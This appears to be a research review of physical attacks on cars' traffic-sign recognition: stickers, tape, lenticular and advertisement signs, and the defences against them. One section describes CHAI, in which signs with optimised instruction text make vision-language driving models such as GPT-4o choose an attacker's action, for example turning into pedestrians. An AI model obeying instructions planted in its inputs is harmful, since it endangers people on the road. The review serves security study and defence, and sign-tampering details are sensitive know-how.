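The overall success rate was 2 in 30, or 6.67%. In the original papers, the same methods succeeded 51.6% of the time on average when transferred to another research model. Those earlier rates didn't predict which method would do best on these cars. The Eykholt stickers produced one of the two successes despite having the lowest earlier rate, 18.9%, and the method by Jia and colleagues, which had the highest, 89.8%, hid nothing from the cars.

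Three runs per combination are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that works on half of all drives would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 runs, so these attacks don't work on most of the tested functions in bright sun.

It is less clear how far the results apply to other cars. The researchers estimate that the results cover at least 33.2% of the cars with TSR sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is closer to a maximum than a minimum, because they counted the sales of all five listed brands, including one they didn't test, and assumed that every model from a brand behaves like the one tested.

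Nobody outside the company knows why C2's STOP sign recognition is so vulnerable. The researchers suggest that the manufacturer may have tried to reduce false alarms, which could make real signs easier to hide, or that the car may use an older type of model. They reported the results to all four manufacturers.

Map data can't explain the failed attacks, because no map would include temporary signs on a car park roof.

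### Cars that remember signs

One possible reason hiding attacks fail is spatial memorisation, which means storing a detected sign until the car has passed it. To test for this, the team parked each car and showed it a sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the empty spot.

C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time, even after a minute, but C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically drops an object it can no longer detect within about three seconds.

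| Car and sign | Remembers the sign | Attacks that hid it |
|---|---|---|
| C1, STOP | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, STOP | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because C1 resisted all six attacks without it, and the only function the attacks fooled has it. C1's detector may be harder to fool, or the public models may have less in common with it.

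The low speed probably also made hiding a sign harder. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and one second of clear detection would be enough for it to store the sign. At 35 mph, it covers that distance in 3.2 seconds. Some of the attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work at normal speeds, although motion blur could weaken them.

### Every moment, or just one

A car with spatial memorisation stores each sign it detects, so an attack that hides a sign has to work for as long as the car could detect it, while a false sign has to fool the car only once.

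Suppose a car has $m$ separate chances to store a sign as it approaches, and let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate at chance $j$. If the chances are independent, the overall success rates are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance works at all ten only $0.9^{10}\approx 35\%$ of the time. A false sign that works only 10% of the time at each chance works at least once $1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$ of the time.

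Wang and colleagues use this reasoning to recalculate the success of published attacks on research models. They estimate the number of chances as $m=d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance over which the system can normally detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the shortest time the car needs to store a sign.

The result depends heavily on $t$, the time a car needs to store a sign. The parked-car test shows that one second is enough, but a car may need less, so the researchers average over values from 0.05 to 1 second. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. Over that distance, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each chance works on 79% of approaches if the car needs a full second to store a sign, but on only about 1% if it needs 0.05 seconds.

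The recalculation still shows that an average over frames can be misleading. On a model the attacker knew, the Eykholt stickers hid a STOP sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%, but the estimated success rate was 6.6% when the car could remember a sign it had detected, because it had a good chance of detecting the sign at close range.

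Memory also reverses which of SIB's two attacks succeeds more often. Averaged over frames, its hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as its appearing attack on a known model. With memory, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. When the attacks transferred to other models, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

The team didn't test false signs on the four cars, so the figures for false signs are predictions. Later evidence fits them. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, false signs appeared on the displays of two production cars in 97% of runs.

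### Why the moments are not independent

Real video frames are not independent of each other, because the print, the light and the software stay the same throughout an approach. If a sticker hides a sign at 20 metres, it will probably hide it at 19.9 metres too.

This dependence weakens the effect of memory. At the extreme, where an attack either succeeds at all ten moments or fails at all ten, the hiding attack works on 90% of approaches and the false sign on 10%. If the moments form two independent groups of five, and those within each group always agree, the rates are 81% and 19%. With moments that only tend to agree, the true rate should fall between 35% (the rate for independent moments) and 90% for the hiding attack, and between 10% and 65% (again the rate for independent moments) for the false sign.

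The results on the roof also suggest that the runs depend strongly on one another. Every combination of car, sign and pattern either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, which would be unlikely if chance played a large part each time. The result for a given combination may be nearly fixed.

### A false picture that lasts a fraction of a second

A car's memory could prolong the effect of a sign that shows the camera a different picture only briefly. For example, a driver and a windscreen camera may read a lenticular sign differently for about 0.16 seconds, but a car that stores the false picture can act on it long after both see the same picture again.

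It is unclear whether such a short view is enough, because the shortest display in the memory test lasted one second. Some cars may need much less than a second. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which a stop sign shown for a split second in a digital billboard advertisement made Tesla's Autopilot stop the car in the middle of the road.

A car may detect both pictures on a lenticular sign. The result then depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. This question doesn't arise with a billboard, and Wang and colleagues leave it to future research.

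Suppose the sign shows a limit of 60 from far away and 80 from close up. A car that keeps its first reading stores 60, while one that updates its reading stores 80. A driver who read the sign early and looked away still believes the limit is 60. The driver and the updating car would disagree because they read the sign at different times, even if they viewed it from the same angle.

This has practical limits too. If the picture changes at 5 degrees, as in the earlier example, the windscreen camera sees the 80 only within about 9 metres of the sign. At 50 km/h, the sign then leaves the narrow camera's view after about a quarter of a second and the wide camera's view after half a second. A driver who looks at the sign again may also notice that it has changed. No published test covers this case.

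### Speed limits made from tape

The best-known test on production cars is older and much simpler. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports 18 months of work by researchers at the security company McAfee. They first used computer-designed stickers to make a laboratory classifier read a 35 mph sign as 45. They then tested signs with stickers on two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras, a Model S and a Model X, and the Model X read a 35 mph sign as 85.

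The researchers removed the stickers one by one to find out when the attack would stop working. In the end, a single piece of black tape about 5 cm long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the car display 85. Many people who saw the sign didn't realise that anyone had altered it.

In these cars, the driver could also set the cruise control to the detected limit by pulling its lever twice. When the driver did this after the car misread the sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. The misread sign therefore affected the car's speed, but only after the driver had switched on the function, and the driver had plenty of time to intervene.

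McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera, which didn't make the mistake, although the researchers describe this testing as very limited. Tesla stopped using Mobileye systems in 2016, as Fortune (2020) noted, and its newest cars at the time did not appear to read speed-limit signs at all. Tesla's current system does read them, but these results are little evidence of whether it would make the same mistake.

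Mobileye replied that such a change could fool human drivers too, and that it had designed the system to assist a driver, not to drive autonomously, Arkansas Online reported. The first point is hard to reconcile with the people who noticed nothing odd about the sign, since they presumably still read it as 35.

### A speed limit in a lottery advertisement

Nassi and colleagues tested the Mobileye 630 PRO without needing to alter a road sign. The device is an add-on with a windscreen camera and a small display. It warns the driver but cannot brake or steer.

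They first projected speed limits and other signs onto a white screen in the wrong colours and drove towards them at about 25 km/h. The device accepted all of them as real, as well as signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. The researchers, who could observe only its output, concluded that it recognised signs by shape and ignored colour and surroundings.

They then looked for an advertisement that already contained something similar to a speed-limit sign, and chose one showing winning lottery numbers. They changed one number from 35 to 30, because the device recognises a 30 km/h limit but not a 35 km/h one. They printed the advertisement, attached it to the back of a car to imitate a bus advertisement, and followed the car in a closed car park. The device displayed a limit of 30.

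It also displayed a limit of 50, from another lottery number that the researchers hadn't changed. This was an ordinary false alarm, but it shows that an attacker might have to do very little. A person can read the number but knows that it belongs to a lottery. The researchers call their change unnoticeable, which is plausible for anyone who hasn't seen the original, but they didn't test this on people.

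The demonstration is much narrower than the attack the paper describes. In that attack, someone breaks into a printing company's computer and alters an advertisement, which then slows down nearby cars and causes congestion. The researchers didn't test the break-in, and the device can't slow a car down. They also don't report how many times they ran the test or how often it failed.

An advertisement on a moving bus might work differently on cars like C2, C3 and C4, which show a new speed limit only when they pass the sign. A car that stays behind the bus never passes the advertisement, so it may never display the false limit, depending on how its memory handles a sign that keeps moving.

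### On public roads

None of these studies documents a confirmed case of someone using a misleading sign to fool a car on a public road. Most demonstrations on actual cars took place on closed roads, on test tracks or in car parks. In 2020, McAfee called its own work "highly academic at this time", but accepted that an attacker could use such a method to cause harm.

This isn't strong evidence that attacks don't happen, because the researchers were testing methods, not investigating crashes or complaints. If a car briefly shows the wrong limit, its driver has little reason to suspect tampering, and the tape or poster may be gone before anyone checks.

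Accidental misreadings on real roads are better documented. Nassi and colleagues cite a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt, and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down. These incidents show that a false detection can change how a car drives, but not how often an attacker could produce one on purpose.

### Signs that give the car an order

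Some research driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. It can reason about unusual scenes that a fixed list of signs doesn't cover. It can also read any words in the picture and may treat them as instructions.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness. In one example, the model correctly decides to brake for pedestrians crossing in front of the car. When the researchers add a sign with an instruction to turn left, the model decides to do so, although people are still on the crossing. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means that text in the material a language model processes changes what the model does.

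In CHAI, the model reads the sign's words correctly but wrongly follows them, whereas a classifier that takes a 35 for an 85 has misread the sign. A driver would read the same words but wonder who put the sign there and whether it was safe to follow. A conventional TSR system would have no class for the sign and would probably ignore it.

Making a model better at reading text doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. The attack worked better on OpenAI's GPT-4o than on the smaller InternVL2.5, and the researchers think this is because GPT-4o recognises text better.

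The wording and colours still matter. A sign saying "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme and worked in another. To find effective signs, the researchers had a language model suggest short phrases, and then searched for the combination of phrase and colours that worked on the most pictures:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i;\pi))=y_i\big]$$

In this black-box attack, $\pi$ is the sign's phrase and colours, and $g$ adds the sign to street picture $I_i$. The model $f$ receives the resulting picture and the driving system's questions $p$. A picture scores one if the model outputs the action $y_i$ that the attacker wants, and zero otherwise.

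A separate comparison measured the effects of wording and colour, using only signs meant to make the car proceed. With GPT-4o, a randomly chosen phrase with optimised colours worked in 58% of cases. Phrases from the search worked in 66% of cases with plain colours, and optimising both wording and colour raised the rate to 84%.

The driving tests used DriveLM, a research system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then chooses an action. The researchers added the signs digitally to still pictures from nuScenes. With GPT-4o as the model, the system chose the attacker's action in 81.8% of cases on the pictures used in the search and 81.9% on new ones. No car moved in these tests, so they don't show whether a car would have carried out the action or whether a separate braking system would have stopped it.

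The team also printed signs for a small robot car with another robot blocking its path. The safe answer was to stop, but the sign told the car to go on. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street pictures | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
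| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign matter most for InternVL2.5, which chose the attacker's action on a third of new street pictures even with no attack. The sign therefore added only about 18 percentage points, compared with about 80 for GPT-4o.

In the robot tests without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that had held the signs. A sign with irrelevant words would have been a better control, because it would separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of having any sign in the scene. Still, GPT-4o's explanations support the researchers' account. One explanation mentioned that the robot could hit something if it moved forward, but ended with the decision to go on because the sign suggested that this was safe.

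The attack can also override a real traffic sign. In one picture containing a stop sign, GPT-4o recommended stopping, but after the researchers added their own sign, it recommended turning left. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, at least in single examples. People who don't know the language might not understand such a sign, but the model can still follow it.

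None of this shows that a car on sale would obey a stranger's sign. The team tested general-purpose models from 2024 that had no special training for driving, and the only vehicle was the small robot. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, written for The Drive, Ismail (2026) concluded that CHAI wasn't necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. He noted that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign can still detect crossing traffic and brake. He found CHAI more alarming than a missed sign because a written instruction on a sign can trick the AI into overriding such safeguards.

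## What would stop a sign from being read two ways?

Each defence removes only some of the causes of disagreement between driver and camera. An infrared-blocking filter removes patterns in infrared light, and GhostBuster targets the flickering lamp, but neither changes what the camera sees in steady visible light. Better training and a test for non-signs make a classifier harder to fool with a flat print. Defending against a lenticular sign requires a second view or information from a source other than the sign.

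### Training on altered pictures

In adversarial training, a classifier learns from altered pictures as well as ordinary ones, always with the correct label. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss $\ell_f(x,y)$, which is large when the network does badly at giving picture $x$ its true label $y$. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced it with

$$\ell_f^{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\alpha\,\ell_f(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_f(\tilde{x},y)$$

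where $\tilde{x}$ is an altered version of the same picture. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so both versions counted equally, and the network had to read both correctly to make the sum small.

The team altered the pictures with the fast gradient sign method, which in a single step moves every colour value by the same amount in whichever direction increases the loss. Their own attack takes about a minute per picture, so one pass through the 86,000 training pictures would have taken about 60 days if computed one at a time. The classifier was therefore trained on a cruder attack than the one it would face. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 98.5% to 96.37%.

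In return, the attack's success rate on unchanged digital files dropped from 54.34% to 2.53% for altered traffic signs, and from 85.71% to 11.42% for logos. Custom signs succeeded in 6.67% of cases. A logo was now more than four times as likely to fool the classifier as an altered traffic sign. The training had used only altered traffic signs, with no logos.

In a test described in an appendix to the paper, the attack started from 1,000 GTSRB test pictures and still succeeded against the defended classifier in 36.35% of cases, down from 99.07%. The test left out the masking and resizing that a printed sign needs, so it doesn't predict how often the attack would succeed on a road. But the higher rate shows that 2.53% is not a general measure of how well the defence works. The team didn't repeat the drive-by tests with the defended classifier.

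The weakness against unfamiliar pictures also appears outside traffic signs. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Adversarial training cut the success of targeted attacks from 100% to 22.9% when they started from the kind of picture the network had trained on. Attacks that started from other photographs still succeeded up to 54.9% of the time. Adding a few altered outside pictures to the training made the network more resistant, even to pictures from collections not used in training.

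None of this helps against a lenticular sign. Suppose the driver sees "speed limit 60" and the camera records a clear picture of "no overtaking". The correct label for that picture is "no overtaking", which is also the label the attacker wants. Training the classifier to label it "speed limit 60" would teach it to misread every real "no overtaking" sign.

### Rejecting things that aren't signs

A classifier with a fixed list of signs labels even a logo as one of them, so researchers add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest detector rejects any image for which the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, but it fails against an attacker who has optimised the image for high confidence.

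*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) examined six detectors meant to catch unfamiliar pictures, and reports attacks with success rates close to 100% in most cases. The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of the pictures it was supposed to accept. One detector, ODIN, caught more than 78% of unaltered unfamiliar pictures, but missed at least 97% of ordinary photographs that the researchers had altered to resemble one of the network's classes. Another, which changes how the network learns to assign confidence, missed up to 47.5% of the altered photographs.

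A newer approach checks whether the parts of an answer fit together. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, trained separate networks to name a sign's class, colour and shape. They then wrote rules such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal" for all 43 GTSRB classes. Each rule $\varphi_i$ has a weight $w_i$ learned from real signs, and the picture's outlier score is

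$$D(x)=-\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

where $\varphi_i(x)$ is 1 if the picture obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. In one example, the network labels something a stop sign although its shape isn't octagonal. The broken rule has a weight of about 4.89, so the score rises by that amount. This would count against the round logo that the DARTS pipeline accepted as a stop sign.

The rules work poorly alone but improve a good detector. Adding them to a group of networks that judge each picture together cut the false-positive rate from 0.86% to 0.54%, at the setting that finds 95% of true positives. The test pictures were ordinary scenes, objects and random noise, not attacks.

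An attacker could also choose a target that fits the rules. A round logo with a red edge could imitate a speed limit sign, and DiffSign's red octagon with a painted ghost is already the right colour and shape for a stop sign. A further rule requiring the word "STOP" might reject the ghost, but the attacker could then try to fool the network that reads the word. Independence between the networks also matters. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier let the class, colour and shape networks share most of their layers, adding the rules raised the false-positive rate slightly, from 3.28% to 3.67%.

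Even without an attacker, sign readers do not reliably reject unfamiliar objects. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a sign reader with 41 classes and an "unknown" label, designed for small in-car computers. The system correctly called an unfamiliar blue direction board "unknown" with 91% confidence, but it classified a decorative blue board with white text as a direction sign with 89% confidence.

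*SignRAG* (2025) compares each picture with stored descriptions of known signs and measures how closely the nearest ones match. Advertisements and signs outside its scope matched clearly less closely than the signs it was meant to read, so a simple cutoff could filter them out. But the whole system took an average of 3.99 seconds per picture. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 55 metres in that time, which is more than the whole approach to a typical sign.

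A lenticular sign passes all of these tests, because the camera sees a standard sign with the right colours, shape and lettering.

### A second camera at another height

Two cameras at different heights could expose a lenticular sign by recording different pictures of it. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the geometry shows when it should work.

Suppose the print has horizontal ridges and changes picture at an angle $\beta$. A camera or an eye at height $h$, below a sign centred at height $H$, sees the change at a distance of $(H-h)/\tan\beta$. For a sign at 2.1 m and a change at 5 degrees, the distances are:

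| Viewpoint | Height | Distance at which the picture changes |
|---|---|---|
| Roof camera | 1.9 m | 2.3 m |
| Windscreen camera | 1.3 m | 9.1 m |
| Car driver | 1.1 m | 11.4 m |
| Bumper camera | 0.5 m | 18.3 m |

The bumper and windscreen cameras read the sign differently from 18.3 to 9.1 metres away. This stretch includes all of the one where the driver and the windscreen camera differ, and at 50 km/h it starts half a second earlier. For any two viewpoints below the sign, the length of the stretch is their difference in height divided by $\tan\beta$. The height difference between the two cameras is four times that between the driver and the windscreen camera, so their stretch is four times as long.

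The extra camera has to be lower than the driver's eyes. If the border between the pictures lies between the driver's eyes and the windscreen camera, it also lies between the windscreen camera and anything lower than the driver's eyes. A roof camera would not help at that moment, because it would see the same false picture as the windscreen camera.

The larger gap also reduces the problem of mixed pictures. For a 60 cm sign with a perfectly sharp change, the bumper camera would see all of one picture while the windscreen camera saw all of the other at distances between 14.9 and 12.6 metres. That lasts only about five frames at 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, but the driver and the windscreen camera would never see two whole, different pictures at the same time.

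An attacker could try a lens with narrower bands, so that the pictures repeat. At 15 metres, the windscreen camera sees the sign at 3.1 degrees, the driver at 3.8 and the bumper camera at 6.1. With bands two degrees wide, both cameras could see the false picture while the driver, in the band between them, saw the other one. But this difference would last only briefly, and all three would see the picture change several times during the approach.

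A bumper camera collects more dirt than one behind the windscreen, and the car in front blocks its view more easily. Carmakers would also have to make sure it could read a sign from nearly 20 metres away.

Most research on using several cameras deals with flat prints. Tarchoun and colleagues suggested combining views as a defence because their patches were much less effective from other angles. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same group later found that a patch made for a single-view detector did poorly against a detector that combines views.

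Răduţoiu and colleagues ran a laboratory test with three cameras, each with its own copy of the detector YOLOv3. Using several cameras gave some protection against older attacks, but less when the attacker optimised the patch for several views at once. Their new attack was 11% more effective against the three cameras than earlier attacks, and they conclude that several cameras alone don't protect a car.

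A lenticular sign is harder to adapt to several views. To fool both the bumper and windscreen cameras in the example above while the driver saw the other picture, an attacker would need narrow, repeating bands, and even then the sign would work only briefly. But because the three cameras in this test were at the same height, in a line between the side mirrors, a print with horizontal ridges would show them all nearly the same picture. The cameras would be more useful against a print with vertical ridges.

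### Comparing readings during the approach

A car with only one camera can compare its readings over time. But if the print changes at 5 degrees, a narrow-angle windscreen camera moving at 50 km/h has only about a quarter of a second to record the second picture before the sign leaves its view.

A majority vote across the camera's readings would miss a sign that changes at close range. If the software reads the sign from 30 metres onwards, the sign shows its first picture for about six-sevenths of the distance before it leaves view, so the vote would discard the later readings. The software would have to treat a lasting change of class as suspicious, even if it happened late, while allowing for ordinary mistakes at long range, where a blurred 60 may look like an 80. It can wait for the close-up readings because the EU's speed-assistance rules allow the system up to two seconds after the car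 has passed the sign. A car that stores its first reading would need to check it against later ones.

The approach check fails where the lenticular attack is strongest. Suppose the sign is at the driver's eye height of 1.1 m and shows a false picture when viewed from more than one degree above that level. A roof camera at 1.9 m would see only the false picture within about 46 metres of the sign, so its readings would stay consistent over that distance. But a windscreen camera in the same car would see the driver's picture until the car was 11.5 metres away. If the print changed sharply enough, the two cameras would show different pictures for about 34 metres, or 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h.

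Researchers have tested checks over time on stickers, which leave different traces. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, built on the observation that a misreading caused by stickers often changes when the picture gets brighter or darker, while a correct reading usually survives. Their program compares the confidences $g(x)$ for the original picture with $g(x')$ for the changed one:

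$$J=\min\big(D(g(x),g(x')),\,D(g(x'),g(x))\big),\qquad D(p,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Suppose a classifier knows only two signs and gives a stickered stop sign 98% for "speed limit 35" and 2% for "stop". If brightening the picture changes these to 30% and 70%, $J$ is about 1.09. If they change only to 95% and 5%, $J$ is about 0.01. In this invented example, a threshold between the two values would separate the cases. The program flags each frame where $J$ exceeds the threshold and treats the sign as tampered with if at least half of the recent frames are flagged.

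Voting helps only if the detector is usually right on a single frame. With 11 independent frames, a majority vote is right 92% of the time if the detector is right on 70% of frames, but only 25% of the time if it is right on 40%. Neighbouring video frames are far from independent, so the real gain is smaller. Kaur and colleagues tested the method on videos of real signs with stickers, but they assumed the software could follow each sign perfectly from frame to frame. On a lenticular sign, each clear frame contains a genuine picture that should survive brightening, so the test would not detect a problem.

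Another check compares two models' outputs on the same frame. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed stop sign from 50 metres. The researchers had altered the sign to hide it from an object detector, and the detector missed it at 25 and 20 metres. A segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign, and the disagreement revealed the attack. This attack was easier to catch because the pattern targeted only the object detector. With a lenticular sign, both models would receive the same picture and agree, so the check would not reveal the problem.

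*AD²* (2026) proposes learning such inconsistencies from examples instead of setting rules for them. Its detector is meant for systems that turn camera images directly into driving decisions, and it combines overlapping pictures from three cameras at two successive moments. Two moments are enough to catch a sudden disturbance, but they would show a lenticular sign changing only if the car crossed the border between the sign's pictures during that interval.

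### Maps, other sensors and common sense

Pavlitska and colleagues argue that other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can't make up for a camera's mistake, because only the camera can recognise a traffic sign. Sitawarin and colleagues are more hopeful that lidar, radar or satellite positioning could show that a sign doesn't fit its surroundings, but they left this to future work. Both views can be right, because lidar can't tell a 30 from an 80 in flat print but could help show that the "sign" is on the back of a moving van. Satellite positioning can locate the car on a map that already contains the speed limit.

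A map is most useful when an attack hides a permanent sign, because it can still give the car a limit that the camera has missed. It can also show that an 80 is suspect on a street with a limit of 30. But when the map and the camera disagree, the car has to choose between them, and in most cases the sign may well be right. Roadworks, new limits and mapping errors probably cause far more conflicts than tampering does. If one conflict in 1,000 came from an attack, a car that always followed the map would reject one false sign but also ignore the camera in the other 999 conflicts. Some of those would come from map errors, and others from temporary limits that protect people working on the road.

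As a compromise, the car could accept a limit lower than the one on its map but require the driver to confirm a higher one before it speeds up. Most roadworks signs would then still work. However, a false low limit could slow the car needlessly, and the driver would have to confirm a real increase until the map was updated. Slowing gently would at least reduce the danger from traffic behind.

Plausibility checks are better at limiting the size of errors than at preventing them. A jump from 35 to 85 mph, as in the McAfee test, should look suspicious on most roads, but a change from 35 to 45, a mistake McAfee's laboratory classifier made, would not. Checking the type of road helps in the same way, since a limit of 130 km/h makes sense on a motorway but not on a street lined with parked cars.

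The speed of other traffic is weaker evidence. If every car nearby is doing 50, a reading of 120 is probably wrong. But drivers often exceed the limit, a quiet road may have no other cars to compare with, and cars with the same software may all be following the same false sign. None of the studies described here tested a map, road-type or traffic check against a misleading sign.

### Inspectors, drivers and regulators

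An inspector can find a lenticular sign without electronics by looking at it from more than one height. From 2 metres away, an inspector whose eyes are at 1.6 m looks up at a sign centred at 2.1 m at an angle of 14 degrees. If the inspector crouches until their eyes are at 0.9 m, the angle increases to 31 degrees. All three signs in the indoor test changed with the same 17-degree difference. The ridges may also be visible from that close. A single photograph from a passing vehicle could miss both the change and the ridges.

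Other attacks need different inspections. Retroreflective patches are easiest to see at night under headlamps, and finding an infrared pattern requires a camera without an infrared filter. Neither inspection would catch an advertisement on a van that has already driven away. Cars could report places where camera readings repeatedly differ from the map, so that road authorities know where to inspect, although most reports would probably be due to outdated maps.

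Drivers can correct a mistake only if they notice it in time. With speed assistance, they can press the accelerator harder or brake. Relying on drivers to make corrections works fairly well against a wrong number on a display, less well against sudden braking, and not at all when no one in the vehicle is watching the road.

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is UN Regulation 155, which entered into force in January 2021. It requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system and to assess the risks to each type of vehicle and protect against them. The original text lists example threats, including fake satellite-positioning messages, but doesn't mention misleading road signs. A carmaker could cover such signs under its general duty to assess risks, but the regulation sets no test that a sign-recognition system must pass.

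Industry standards treat accidental and deliberate causes of misreading separately. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a camera misjudging an unusual scene. Deliberate attacks fall under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. A 3 that dirt has turned into an 8 is therefore a safety problem, but it becomes a security problem if someone made the change with tape, even if the camera records the same picture. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Later amendments may have changed the details of these documents.
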